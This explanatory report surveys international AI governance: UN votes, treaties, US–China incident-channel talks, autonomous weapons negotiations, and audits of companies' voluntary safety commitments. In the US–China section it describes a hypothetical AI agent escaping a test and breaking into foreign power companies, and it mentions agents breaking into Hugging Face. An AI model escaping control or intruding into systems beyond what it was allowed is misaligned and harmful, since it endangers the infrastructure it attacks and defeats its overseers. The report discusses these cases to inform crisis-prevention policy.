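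Parties to the treaty must ensure that their public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. For private companies, each state can either apply the same obligations or choose its own "other appropriate measures". States may exempt activities that protect national security, and the treaty does not cover defence. The parties will report to each other at a regular conference, but no court or inspector will check their reports.

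A government with decent laws on privacy and discrimination could therefore join without changing much. The convention might matter more in a country where such laws are weak or where a later government wants to repeal them. It does little about loss of control or a race between developers, which were not the problems its drafters had in mind. If the synthesis by Hoffman's team is right that treaties have most of their effect around the time of signing, the convention may have achieved something despite its slow ratification. But it lacks the enforcement mechanisms that were associated with better results in treaties outside trade and finance.

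### How agreement at the UN broke down

In 2024 the United States and China each got an AI resolution through the General Assembly without a vote. The United States supported China's resolution that July on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. Later decisions on civilian AI have been more divided.

| Date | Decision | Result |
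|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | US-led resolution on safe and trustworthy AI | Adopted without a vote |
| July 2024 | China-led resolution on AI capacity | Adopted without a vote |
| August 2025 | Creation of the panel and the Dialogue | Adopted without a vote |
| February 2026 | Approval of the panel's 40 members | 117 for, 2 against, 2 abstentions |
| November 2026 | Russian-led draft on the UN's role (in committee) | 79 for, 57 against, 47 abstentions |

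The United States and Paraguay cast the two votes against the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* (2026). The United States argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate. Its objection did not stop the appointments, since the other member states could approve them without its support.

The November draft split the members much more evenly. It would endorse the UN as a place for governments to discuss how civilian AI can help development, and it would support the panel and the Dialogue. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Коммерсантъ, adds that the draft has 13 points, including one that human rights must be respected throughout an AI system's life. The co-sponsors were Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua.

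EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release, gives the countries' reasons. The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that the draft was meant to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before the real discussions there had begun. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural. Russia replied that the draft duplicated nothing, and Cuba wanted developing countries to have a real part in making AI and setting its rules.

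Most of these opponents distrusted the sponsors and the procedure. They had not voted against the panel nine months earlier, so they were probably not rejecting a UN role in AI. Their disagreement is less fundamental than the vote suggests, but it may be just as hard to overcome, because any stronger UN text would also need sponsors and a procedure. The full Assembly is due to consider the draft in December, but Assembly resolutions of this kind are not binding even if they pass.

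Governments are deadlocked despite wide attention to AI, and agreement was easier to reach when few of them cared about the subject. In the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, 128 of the 194 delegations that spoke raised AI, up from five four years earlier, according to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026). More delegations mentioned AI than climate change or human rights.

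The Security Council is the closest thing the UN has to a comprehensive authority because it can impose obligations on every state. On 23 September it held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France, which chaired the meeting, argued that AI makes dangerous cyber, biological and chemical knowledge easier to obtain, and that the subject therefore falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States and Russia can each veto any binding decision. At a debate a year before, the United States had already rejected centralised control by international bodies, and Russia had said that Council work on AI would duplicate efforts elsewhere, according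 to the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*.

In November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged states to agree within a year on an inclusive global framework for managing AI risks (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue it. The negotiators who acted quickly after Chernobyl had drafts to work from and the support of both superpowers. An AI framework would have the support of a scientific panel, but there is no draft yet and the United States does not support it.

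### China's proposed organisation

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to be based in Shanghai. In June 2026 it was still a proposal. It had a statement of purpose but no official list of members and no agreed arrangements for funding or making decisions.

*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, a study written mostly at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compares the proposed organization with 14 other AI instruments and institutions. It scores each text from 0 to 1 on how much it emphasises sovereignty, development, openness, rights and safety, then adds the first three scores and subtracts the last two. A positive result means that a body leans towards sovereignty and development, and a negative result means rights and safety. The study also rates the breadth of each membership and gives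 one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership.

| Institution | Breadth of membership (0–1) | Orientation | Formal machinery (0–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO, as proposed | 1.00 | +2.0 | 1 |
| UNESCO's recommendation | 1.00 | +1.0 | 3 |
| UN panel and Dialogue | 1.00 | 0.0 | 3 |
| Council of Europe convention | 0.40 | −1.5 | 4 |
| EU AI Act | 0.33 | −2.0 | 5 |
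| Network of safety institutes | 0.25 | −1.0 | 3 |

WAICO would be open to any state, apply no test of political values and focus on development. No working multilateral body does all three. None of the eight Western-led cases in the full set got the top score for attention to the gap between rich and poor countries. China has therefore found a real demand, whatever its other motives.

The index supports few conclusions beyond that. A score of zero may mean that a text stresses rights and safety as well as development, or that it hardly mentions any of them. The subtraction also treats safety as the opposite of development, although a poor country may want both. The formal machinery score counts offices and rules, regardless of what they achieve. Even so, none of the four universal cases scored above 3 for machinery, and all four cases that scored 4 or 5 had limited membership.

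The study uses the political scientists Julia Morse and Robert Keohane's idea of competitive regime creation, in which dissatisfied states build a new institution to contest the rules of existing ones. China is doing this with WAICO while also supporting the UN. According to Mills, China's Xiong'an Vision statement of October 2026 called for AI regulation centred on the UN and for more open-source cooperation with developing countries. WAICO is compatible with China's support for the UN as long as it mainly spreads technology and training, but would conflict with it if WAICO began to write its own safety standards.

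Other studies have mapped more of the field, with results that depend on what they count. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) reviews several. One sorted initiatives by whether they were new or belonged to an older organisation, and by whether states or others led them. Another listed six kinds of commitment, from ethical codes to international agreements. A third compared 84 sets of ethical guidelines and found that they used the same few principles but differed on what the principles meant. Natorski finds it paradoxical that there are so many frameworks but few states take part continuously in the important ones. He also argues that companies and civil society are more visible in these forums than in traditional diplomacy, but that states still set the agenda and make the decisions. If he is right, opening another forum to everyone will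 achieve little unless the most influential governments want something from it.

### A coalition of democracies or a universal body

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposes a coalition of democracies as a way round the deadlock. Members would share advanced chips and chipmaking equipment with each other and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their tests for dangerous capabilities, spread the economic benefits of AI among themselves, help defend each other against hostile AI and reject the use of AI for repression. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would start with countries that already agree, then admit others that met its standards, and ideally include the whole world eventually.

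This is a club in Nordhaus's sense, with a better penalty than most clubs have. The most advanced chips depend on a few firms in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States, so a coalition of democracies could shut others out with fairly little harm to itself. Amodei's company has a commercial interest in the plan because it competes with the Chinese developers that chip controls hold back. His argument therefore needs careful checking, though this interest does not make it wrong.

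The penalty would affect outsiders differently. A middle-sized country that wants chips can get them by adopting the coalition's standards. To join, China would have to give up AI-assisted repression, which its leaders may see as giving up part of their system of government. If a country cannot realistically join, the penalty will slow it down without giving it a reason to adopt the coalition's safety rules, and may even encourage it to build its own chips sooner.

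In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, a reply published by the Toda Institute, Ryan (2026) argues that the plan fails on verification and legitimacy, because inspectors need to see where the risks are, including outside the coalition, and states are more likely to follow rules they helped to write. Amodei's essay mentions developing countries once, as recipients of benefits, although many would suffer badly from an attack because they have weak health systems and poor cyber defences. Ryan points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA were built for rivals as well as friends.

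Ryan raises the failure to agree on inspections for biological weapons in 2001 as the best objection, and answers that a hard problem is a reason to start early. He proposes four steps:

- a General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI
- a central role in setting standards for the states most exposed to the risks
- verification methods that work between rivals, based on experience with arms control
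- a body with broad legitimacy that can certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary

The last of these would be close to a comprehensive authority, and the November vote shows how far away that is. Fifty-seven states opposed a text that only affirmed the UN's role as a forum. Ryan is persuasive about what a coalition would lack, but he does not explain why the United States or China would give such powers to a wider body.

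The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a middle option from nuclear history. It grew out of talks that began in London in 1975, when seven countries that exported nuclear technology, including the United States and the Soviet Union, met to agree on limits to what they would sell. It now has 48 members. Its founders belonged because they had the technology, not because they shared political values. This suggests choosing the members of an AI coalition to suit its task. Democracies can control the supply of advanced chips among themselves, but an agreement to limit dangerous AI development needs China.

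Amodei's position had moved some way in this direction by September. He told the Security Council that all countries could support narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also asked for ways to verify states' commitments and common global standards for testing models. He and Ryan still disagree over who should control chips and who should have the authority to restrict a dangerous system, but they disagree less over whether to deal with rivals at all.

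### Whether fragmentation is a strength

Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp asked in 2020 whether AI governance should have one central institution or many separate ones. They drew on the history of trade, environmental and security bodies, and found that each choice had drawbacks.

A central institution would have more political weight and be cheaper to run and to take part in. The lower cost matters most to small states, which cannot send experts to every meeting. The number of possible overlaps also grows quickly with the number of institutions, from 105 pairs among fifteen institutions to 4,950 among a hundred. Most pairs are unrelated, but a diplomat from a small country still has to work out which ones overlap.

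On the other hand, central institutions tend to be slow, and a badly designed one is difficult to replace. They also face a trade-off between breadth and depth. Separate institutions can each make this trade-off differently and try out different methods.

Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought two further considerations depended on how a central body was designed. A strong one could stop forum shopping, though moving to a new forum is sometimes the only way past a deadlock. It could also coordinate policy, though separate institutions sometimes do that on their own. They concluded that a central body for a coherent set of issues might be worthwhile, but that locking in a bad one could be worse than fragmentation. Meanwhile, they said, observers should watch whether the scattered system was organising itself or was inadequate.

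Six years later there is evidence for both. The institutions share information fairly well. The UN panel presented its findings at the Dialogue, and the safety institutes have tested models together. Fragmentation also protected useful work when the United States turned against the UN's work on AI. The US safety institute could keep finding flaws in American products, which would have been harder if it were a department of a UN agency.

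The same institutions have done very little to restrain anyone. None of them limits what developers may build, and the members of the one treaty among them decide for themselves how to apply it to companies. Adding more forums has not filled this gap, and some now spend time on disputes over each other's mandates. In 2027, smaller delegations will have to follow the UN panel's first full report, the Dialogue in New York and the Swiss summit, and many will miss some of this work.

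AI incident reporting looks like the best candidate for the kind of limited central body that Cihon, Maas and Kemp had in mind. Bengio, Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Security Council in September, and Xinhua reports that all four asked for some form of incident reporting, although they disagree about much else. Bengio wanted a common definition of an incident and a shared way to report it. Altman wanted fast, accurate reports and secure channels for warning governments and the operators of critical systems. Amodei wanted states to notify each other of incidents that affect global security. Delangue, whose company had been the victim in July, wanted developers to hand over the full record of what their agents had done.

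Governments could agree to most of this without letting inspectors into a laboratory or accepting a limit on their own developers. The United States and China have already reached a narrow understanding about AI incidents. The OECD published a voluntary reporting framework in February 2025. In a crisis, governments could use it as the first draft of a wider system, as they used the IAEA's guidelines after Chernobyl.

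## US–China understandings and talks on military AI

The understanding on AI incidents is a hard test of gradualism because the United States and China have the most to lose by trusting each other. Both have leading AI developers and large armed forces, and neither will let an outside body judge its conduct. Even a small deal between them would cover most frontier developers, but it would reduce risk only if it changed how at least one country acts.

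### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold formal government talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the meeting produced no joint statement, project or rules. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) link the meeting's failure to the mix of political and technical delegates, and want both sides to send senior officials with real experts.

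The most concrete result came that November in Lima, where Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this point in their published summaries of the meeting. But official talks on AI had already stopped and did not resume for more than two years after Geneva, according to Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing.

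Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to restart intergovernmental talks on AI during Trump's visit to China in May 2026 (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security, according to Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026). Days later, at the end of a summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for such incidents.

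The United States and China issued separate texts, both reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American text promises "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" stands for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), but the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents". The Americans also expected the next round of talks "by" November, while the Chinese expected it "in" November.

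On 10 November Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*). A week later the talks had not yet taken place, and neither government had said who would staff the planned incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*). It is unclear whether the two governments held the talks by the end of November.

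Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him but includes no text from either government, and it is unclear whether China has confirmed his account.

| Understanding | Wording | Where the wording comes from | Status in December 2026 |
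|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | Both governments | Political statement with no means of checking |
| Washington, September 2026 | "a bilateral communication channel" for SI or AI incidents | Both governments, in separate texts | Agreed, with no published rules for using it |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" | Bessent, in an interview | Chinese confirmation unclear |

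### What human control would rule out

Bessent described the Shenzhen understanding in three ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and finally that no major operation should start without a human. The first version would affect almost every use of AI in war. The last would allow an officer to approve an attack by a thousand drones that each choose their own targets.

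The Lima statement is clearer but narrower, covering only the final decision to use nuclear weapons. AI could still interpret the radar and satellite data a president relies on. A contributor to Tsinghua CISS calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and recommends that the two countries agree on red lines within those systems. These red lines matter because a human with five minutes and one source of advice may do little more than confirm what a machine recommends. Petrov's disbelief in 1983 was useful because he had his own reasons to doubt the warning system and was free to act on them.

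The Lima statement probably changed little or nothing in either country's behaviour. The United States had already committed itself in 2022 to keeping humans involved in nuclear decisions, and no government is known to want a machine that can start a nuclear war without human permission. The statement could still help if one side had suspected the other of automating its nuclear forces and was considering doing the same, although a suspicious government would want more than a statement it cannot verify.

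### Trump's refusal of global rules

At the Shenzhen meeting that produced Bessent's understanding, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). Trump had told the UN General Assembly in September that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (Department of Justice).

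Roytburg concludes that the administration's public position and its private diplomacy do not fully match. They are easier to reconcile if Trump objects mainly to other countries having a say over American companies, since an incident channel does not give them one. On this reading, the United States might accept several narrow deals with China while opposing every attempt to combine them into a global system. The deals would then be evidence for gradualism, but not for the hope that partial arrangements grow into comprehensive ones.

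Xi's appeals for cooperation also required China to give up little. He was asking Washington to loosen its controls on advanced chips, and a reputation for responsibility helps China attract poorer countries to WAICO, which it launched in July with 29 members, according to Roytburg. Pakistan, one of those members, warned at the Security Council against using safety as a reason to deny countries technology. Xi's appeals would be more convincing if China gave up something that its own developers or armed forces wanted.

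Neither country has let the talks slow the competition. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said that the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a way to compete, which makes "aggressive action together" very difficult.

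### How a warning could prevent a crisis

The channel is the most practical of the three understandings because it deals with a danger that neither side wants. A text from Tsinghua CISS warns that a rival could easily mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. Suppose an agent escapes from a test at an American company and starts breaking into Chinese power companies, much as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Chinese analysts trace the intrusion to American servers. For a warning to help, five things must happen:

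1. The company notices the escape and tells the US government.
2. American officials decide that the incident is serious and alert Beijing.
3. The Chinese office that receives the alert passes it to the people handling the attack.
4. Those people believe it enough to delay any retaliation.
5. Both sides share technical details and stop the agent.

If the steps succeed independently of one another, the whole sequence works about a third of the time when each step works 80% of the time, and 77% of the time when each works 95% of the time.

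Military hotlines show that the later steps can work. During the Cuban missile crisis, Washington needed almost 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, and the two governments set up a direct line the next year. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the ship. He wanted to keep the Soviets from thinking the United States was joining the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours.

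Such a system can fail even when one side gives notice. In 1995 Norway told Russia in advance that it would launch a research rocket, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crews. They reported a possible missile, and President Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase activated. An AI alert could likewise reach a foreign ministry but not the engineers who need it.

China has also left American calls unanswered when relations were bad. In 2001, after a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane, the US ambassador could not reach Chinese officials for hours. The two defence ministries later agreed to set up a telephone link, but in February 2023, when the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused to take his American counterpart's call. In September 2026 the two governments also promised a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces,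 according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency. US and Soviet naval officers did so under their 1972 agreement on incidents at sea, meeting every year to review what had gone wrong.

For AI, the weakest step may be the first, in which a developer reports an incident to its own government. The US government can't warn China about an escape that the company has not reported, and even Australia, an American ally, waited months to hear about the Medicare breach. A law requiring developers to report such incidents quickly might therefore improve the channel more than any further agreement with Beijing.

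### Whether the other side would believe it

A government could also send a false warning to disguise an attack. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 30% chance that an intrusion is deliberate. They expect the United States to say an intrusion was accidental after 90% of real accidents and 50% of deliberate attacks. Such a warning would lower their estimate from 30% to 19%. If they expected a false warning after only 10% of attacks, the estimate would fall to about 5%. If they expected a warning equally often after accidents and attacks, the estimate would stay at 30%.

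The channel can also make silence more alarming. In the first example, the estimate rises from 30% to 68% if no warning arrives, which is dangerous if there was a real accident and the company failed to tell Washington about it. A channel that depends on unreliable reporting could therefore make some crises worse, which is a stronger objection than the usual complaint that talking achieves nothing.

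Detailed records of what the agent did would help more than assurances. If the sender hands them over and the victim can match them with its own records, lying becomes harder. This allows limited verification without inspectors. But the records could also reveal how a developer's systems work or where the victim's defences are weak, so both governments would have reasons to hold some back.

The two governments would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. A low threshold would fill the channel with reports of minor faults, while a very high one would exclude incidents that people can still contain. For example, California's and New York's laws did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face because it did not meet their thresholds.

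Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* adds that both governments need institutions that can define thresholds, evaluate capabilities and speak with enough authority to sustain an agreement. According to the paper, one or two years of work should lead to narrow measures, beginning with risks that both sides already recognise, such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology. MacCarthy and Schonander would keep export controls and open-source policy out of the talks, which would protect the technical work from the US–China rivalry but do nothing to reduce it.

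A channel between the two governments could prevent an accident from turning into a conflict, but even a perfect one would not limit what either country builds or stop a deliberate attack. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* points out that AI risk includes threats from non-state groups and from systems that do not do what their makers intend, while arms control has dealt mainly with states threatening each other. This helps the channel, because both governments may be victims of the same runaway system or criminal group.

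### The weapons talks in Geneva

Autonomous weapons are harder to limit because armies already want them. The UN describes them as systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties, have discussed them since 2014.

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted a report on autonomous weapons by consensus, according to a United Nations transcript of its chair's remarks to delegates. World Radio Switzerland's *New global accord close to being finalised* reports that the group defined the weapons and affirmed the need for meaningful human control. Campaigners complained that the report left out weapons designed to strike people directly, and that the United States, Russia and their allies had pushed to weaken the text.

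The CCW's review conference in November was to decide whether to open treaty negotiations. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reports that the two organizations had called it "the clearest path available" to binding rules. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia held that existing humanitarian law was enough.

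Løvold (2026), who wants a treaty, reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that a clear majority began the week backing negotiations on a binding protocol, to finish by 2028. At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft called for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

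The experts have until the end of 2028 to write the text. States will decide only afterwards whether to make it binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called this a "significant step forward", while the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate. Delegates will at least have to draft an international instrument, but the United States and Russia can each block a binding one. Bessent had announced the Shenzhen understanding less than a day before the conference ended. The United States was evidently willing to endorse human involvement in general terms, but not to start negotiating a law that might define that involvement.

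Requiring consensus makes this outcome likely. Even if each of 128 states had a 99% chance of accepting a text, independently of the others, all of them would accept it only about 28% of the time. Under the UN's 1958 vehicle agreement, by contrast, a few objectors can stay out of a new regulation without stopping other countries from adopting it.

Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also leave the CCW, as supporters of a landmine ban did. After the CCW reached only a weak compromise on mines in 1996, a group of states negotiated a separate ban by the end of 1997. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but more than 160 states did, and members have destroyed over 55 million stockpiled mines. The United States has used almost none since 1991. The weak agreement on mines led to a stronger one, but the CCW's work on autonomous weapons may be having the opposite effect,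 by making just enough progress to keep treaty supporters from leaving.

A ban that the great powers don't join might achieve less for autonomous weapons than for landmines, because violations may be harder to detect. Anyone who finds a mine can see that an army has used it. But a drone can fly under human control one day and choose its own target the next, and investigators may not be able to tell from its wreckage which it did.

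### Voluntary declarations and the pull of military advantage

No state can veto a voluntary declaration, but support for these declarations among the leading powers has fallen. Since 2023, governments have met at the REAIM summits on the responsible military use of AI.

| Summit | States endorsing the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
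| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | No | No |

The United States launched a declaration on military AI in February 2023, which more than 50 states later endorsed. The first version included a commitment to human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the version other states endorsed that November left it out. The United States voted for General Assembly resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023 and 2024 and against one in 2025.

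These figures fit a serious criticism of gradualism, that states become less willing to accept limits as their armed forces get better at using the technology. If that criticism is right, the early declarations attracted wide support because they restricted little that anyone could yet do, and each further step will be harder. Similarly, the three Baltic states, Finland and Poland left the landmine ban between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared Russia and wanted mines for their own defence.

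The change in the American position also followed a change of president, so growing military capacity cannot explain all of it. Greater capacity also does not always make states refuse limits, since Washington and Moscow agreed to cap their missiles when each had thousands of nuclear warheads. A weapon's military usefulness seems to matter more than a state's capacity. A machine that could launch nuclear weapons without permission would endanger its owner, while a drone that can still find its target after an enemy jams its radio link is useful. Jamming is constant in Ukraine, and both sides have strong reasons to let drones make more decisions themselves. Chesterman observes that many governments have quietly tolerated Ukraine's use of autonomous weapons because they sympathise with its cause.

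Delay makes weapons harder to restrict. The CCW's members banned blinding lasers early, but they have discussed autonomous weapons for twelve years. In that time, these weapons have gone from a prospect to something that soldiers on both sides of a major war would be reluctant to give up.

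## Whether companies keep their voluntary AI safety commitments

Governments have accepted few limits on themselves, but since 2023 they have obtained many voluntary safety commitments from frontier AI companies. These commitments need no treaty, and companies can start or stop keeping them quickly, so they are a good test of what gradualism achieves without enforcement.

### Four sets of promises

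Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple joined in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft and reward outsiders who report flaws. They said they intended to keep these commitments until laws on the same subjects came into force.

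The promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024 were stricter. Twenty companies agreed to publish safety policies that set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. In the strongest clause, quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

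The G7's code of conduct lists eleven actions for developers, such as testing and incident reporting. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework for the code, a long questionnaire on what each company does to carry out these actions. Twenty organisations answered in the first round. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most capable models. Developers that sign it must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and report serious incidents. Most of the leading American developers signed the whole code, but xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

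| Promise | Who made it | Main duty | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023–2024 | 16 companies | Test models, share information, protect weights | No penalty |
| Seoul, 2024 | 20 companies | Publish risk thresholds and stay below them | No penalty |
| G7 reporting framework, 2025 | 20 organisations in the first round | Answer a questionnaire | No penalty |
| EU code, 2025 | Most large Western developers | Follow a safety framework and report incidents | Possible fines under the AI Act |

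The EU code differs from the others because it is backed by law. A developer that does not sign it must still comply with the AI Act and demonstrate compliance in some other way. If it fails to do so, the Commission can impose fines as large as those for high-risk systems.

### What the audits measured

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for evidence in what each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately answered all 30 questions for each company, agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and settled the rest with their colleagues.

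Anthropic's score for protecting model weights shows how this worked. There were three questions:

- Does the company describe security measures for its weights? Yes. Anthropic described several, including controls that require two people to approve access.
- Does it have a programme for detecting threats from insiders? Yes. Its safety policy indicated that one existed.
- Does it limit access to the weights to staff who need it? No point. The policy discussed access controls in general but did not say that they covered the weights.

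Anthropic scored two points out of three, or 67%. It may well have restricted access without saying so, since a zero can mean either that a company did nothing or that it published nothing. Overall scores ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI, with an average of 53%.

Protecting model weights had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. The paper gives that average as 17% in one place and 23% in another, because the software company Palantir is scored at 0% in the first and 100% in the second. Labelling AI-made audio and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that make neither automatically got full marks.

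The scores are also weak evidence that the commitments changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which is also good publicity, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing non-public information with the government. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first group's business better, which would be the same selection effect that makes treaties look more effective than they are.

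Another audit examined the policies that companies published after the Seoul summit. Eight of the twenty signatories had published nothing by late 2025, including all three Chinese ones. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the other twelve signatories' policies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A policy got 0% on a criterion it did not mention, 50% for a decent but incomplete treatment and 100% for an exemplary one. Policies scored lower for saying "we may consider" a measure than for saying "we will" take it.

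Of the twelve companies audited, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have scored much higher with methods already in use. All twelve scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. The auditors work for SaferAI, which had helped write the policy of G42, the company from the United Arab Emirates that came third.

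The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the newest audit, assesses nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents, test results and a survey of the companies. Seven experts graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged their grades. Anthropic got a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. On existential safety, which concerns plans for controlling very advanced AI, no company got more than a D+. The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI. It keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

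| Audit | What it scored | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Published evidence of promised actions | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| Stelling and colleagues | Wording of safety policies | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
| Future of Life Institute | Safety practices as a whole | Anthropic, C+ | xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, F |

OpenAI got 83% in the first audit and 33% in the second because the first measured it against what it had promised and the second against what a nuclear plant would have to do. Neither audit could show whether OpenAI's staff follow its policies. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI departed from its own draft policy when it released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety documentation the draft called for. The draft also set limits on certain capabilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final policy, published in August,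 left those limits out.

### Companies that rewrote their own rules

OpenAI used to say that it would not release any model above "medium" risk. In April 2025 it revised its Preparedness Framework, the policy that governs such decisions. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would now release "high" risk models with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing a "critical" risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presented the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most, with stronger requirements for reducing them.

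Anthropic made the most debated change in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had said the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Most readers took this as a promise to pause if necessary. In the policy's third version, Anthropic dropped that commitment and moved some of the more demanding safeguards, such as protecting model weights against theft by the most capable states, to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

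Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for replacing its old safety policy. It often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a threshold. The political climate had turned against regulation. And one company might be unable to put in place alone some of the safeguards that future models would need. Anthropic also reported some successes. The old policy had pushed it to build filters against requests for help with biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had broadly copied the policy within months.

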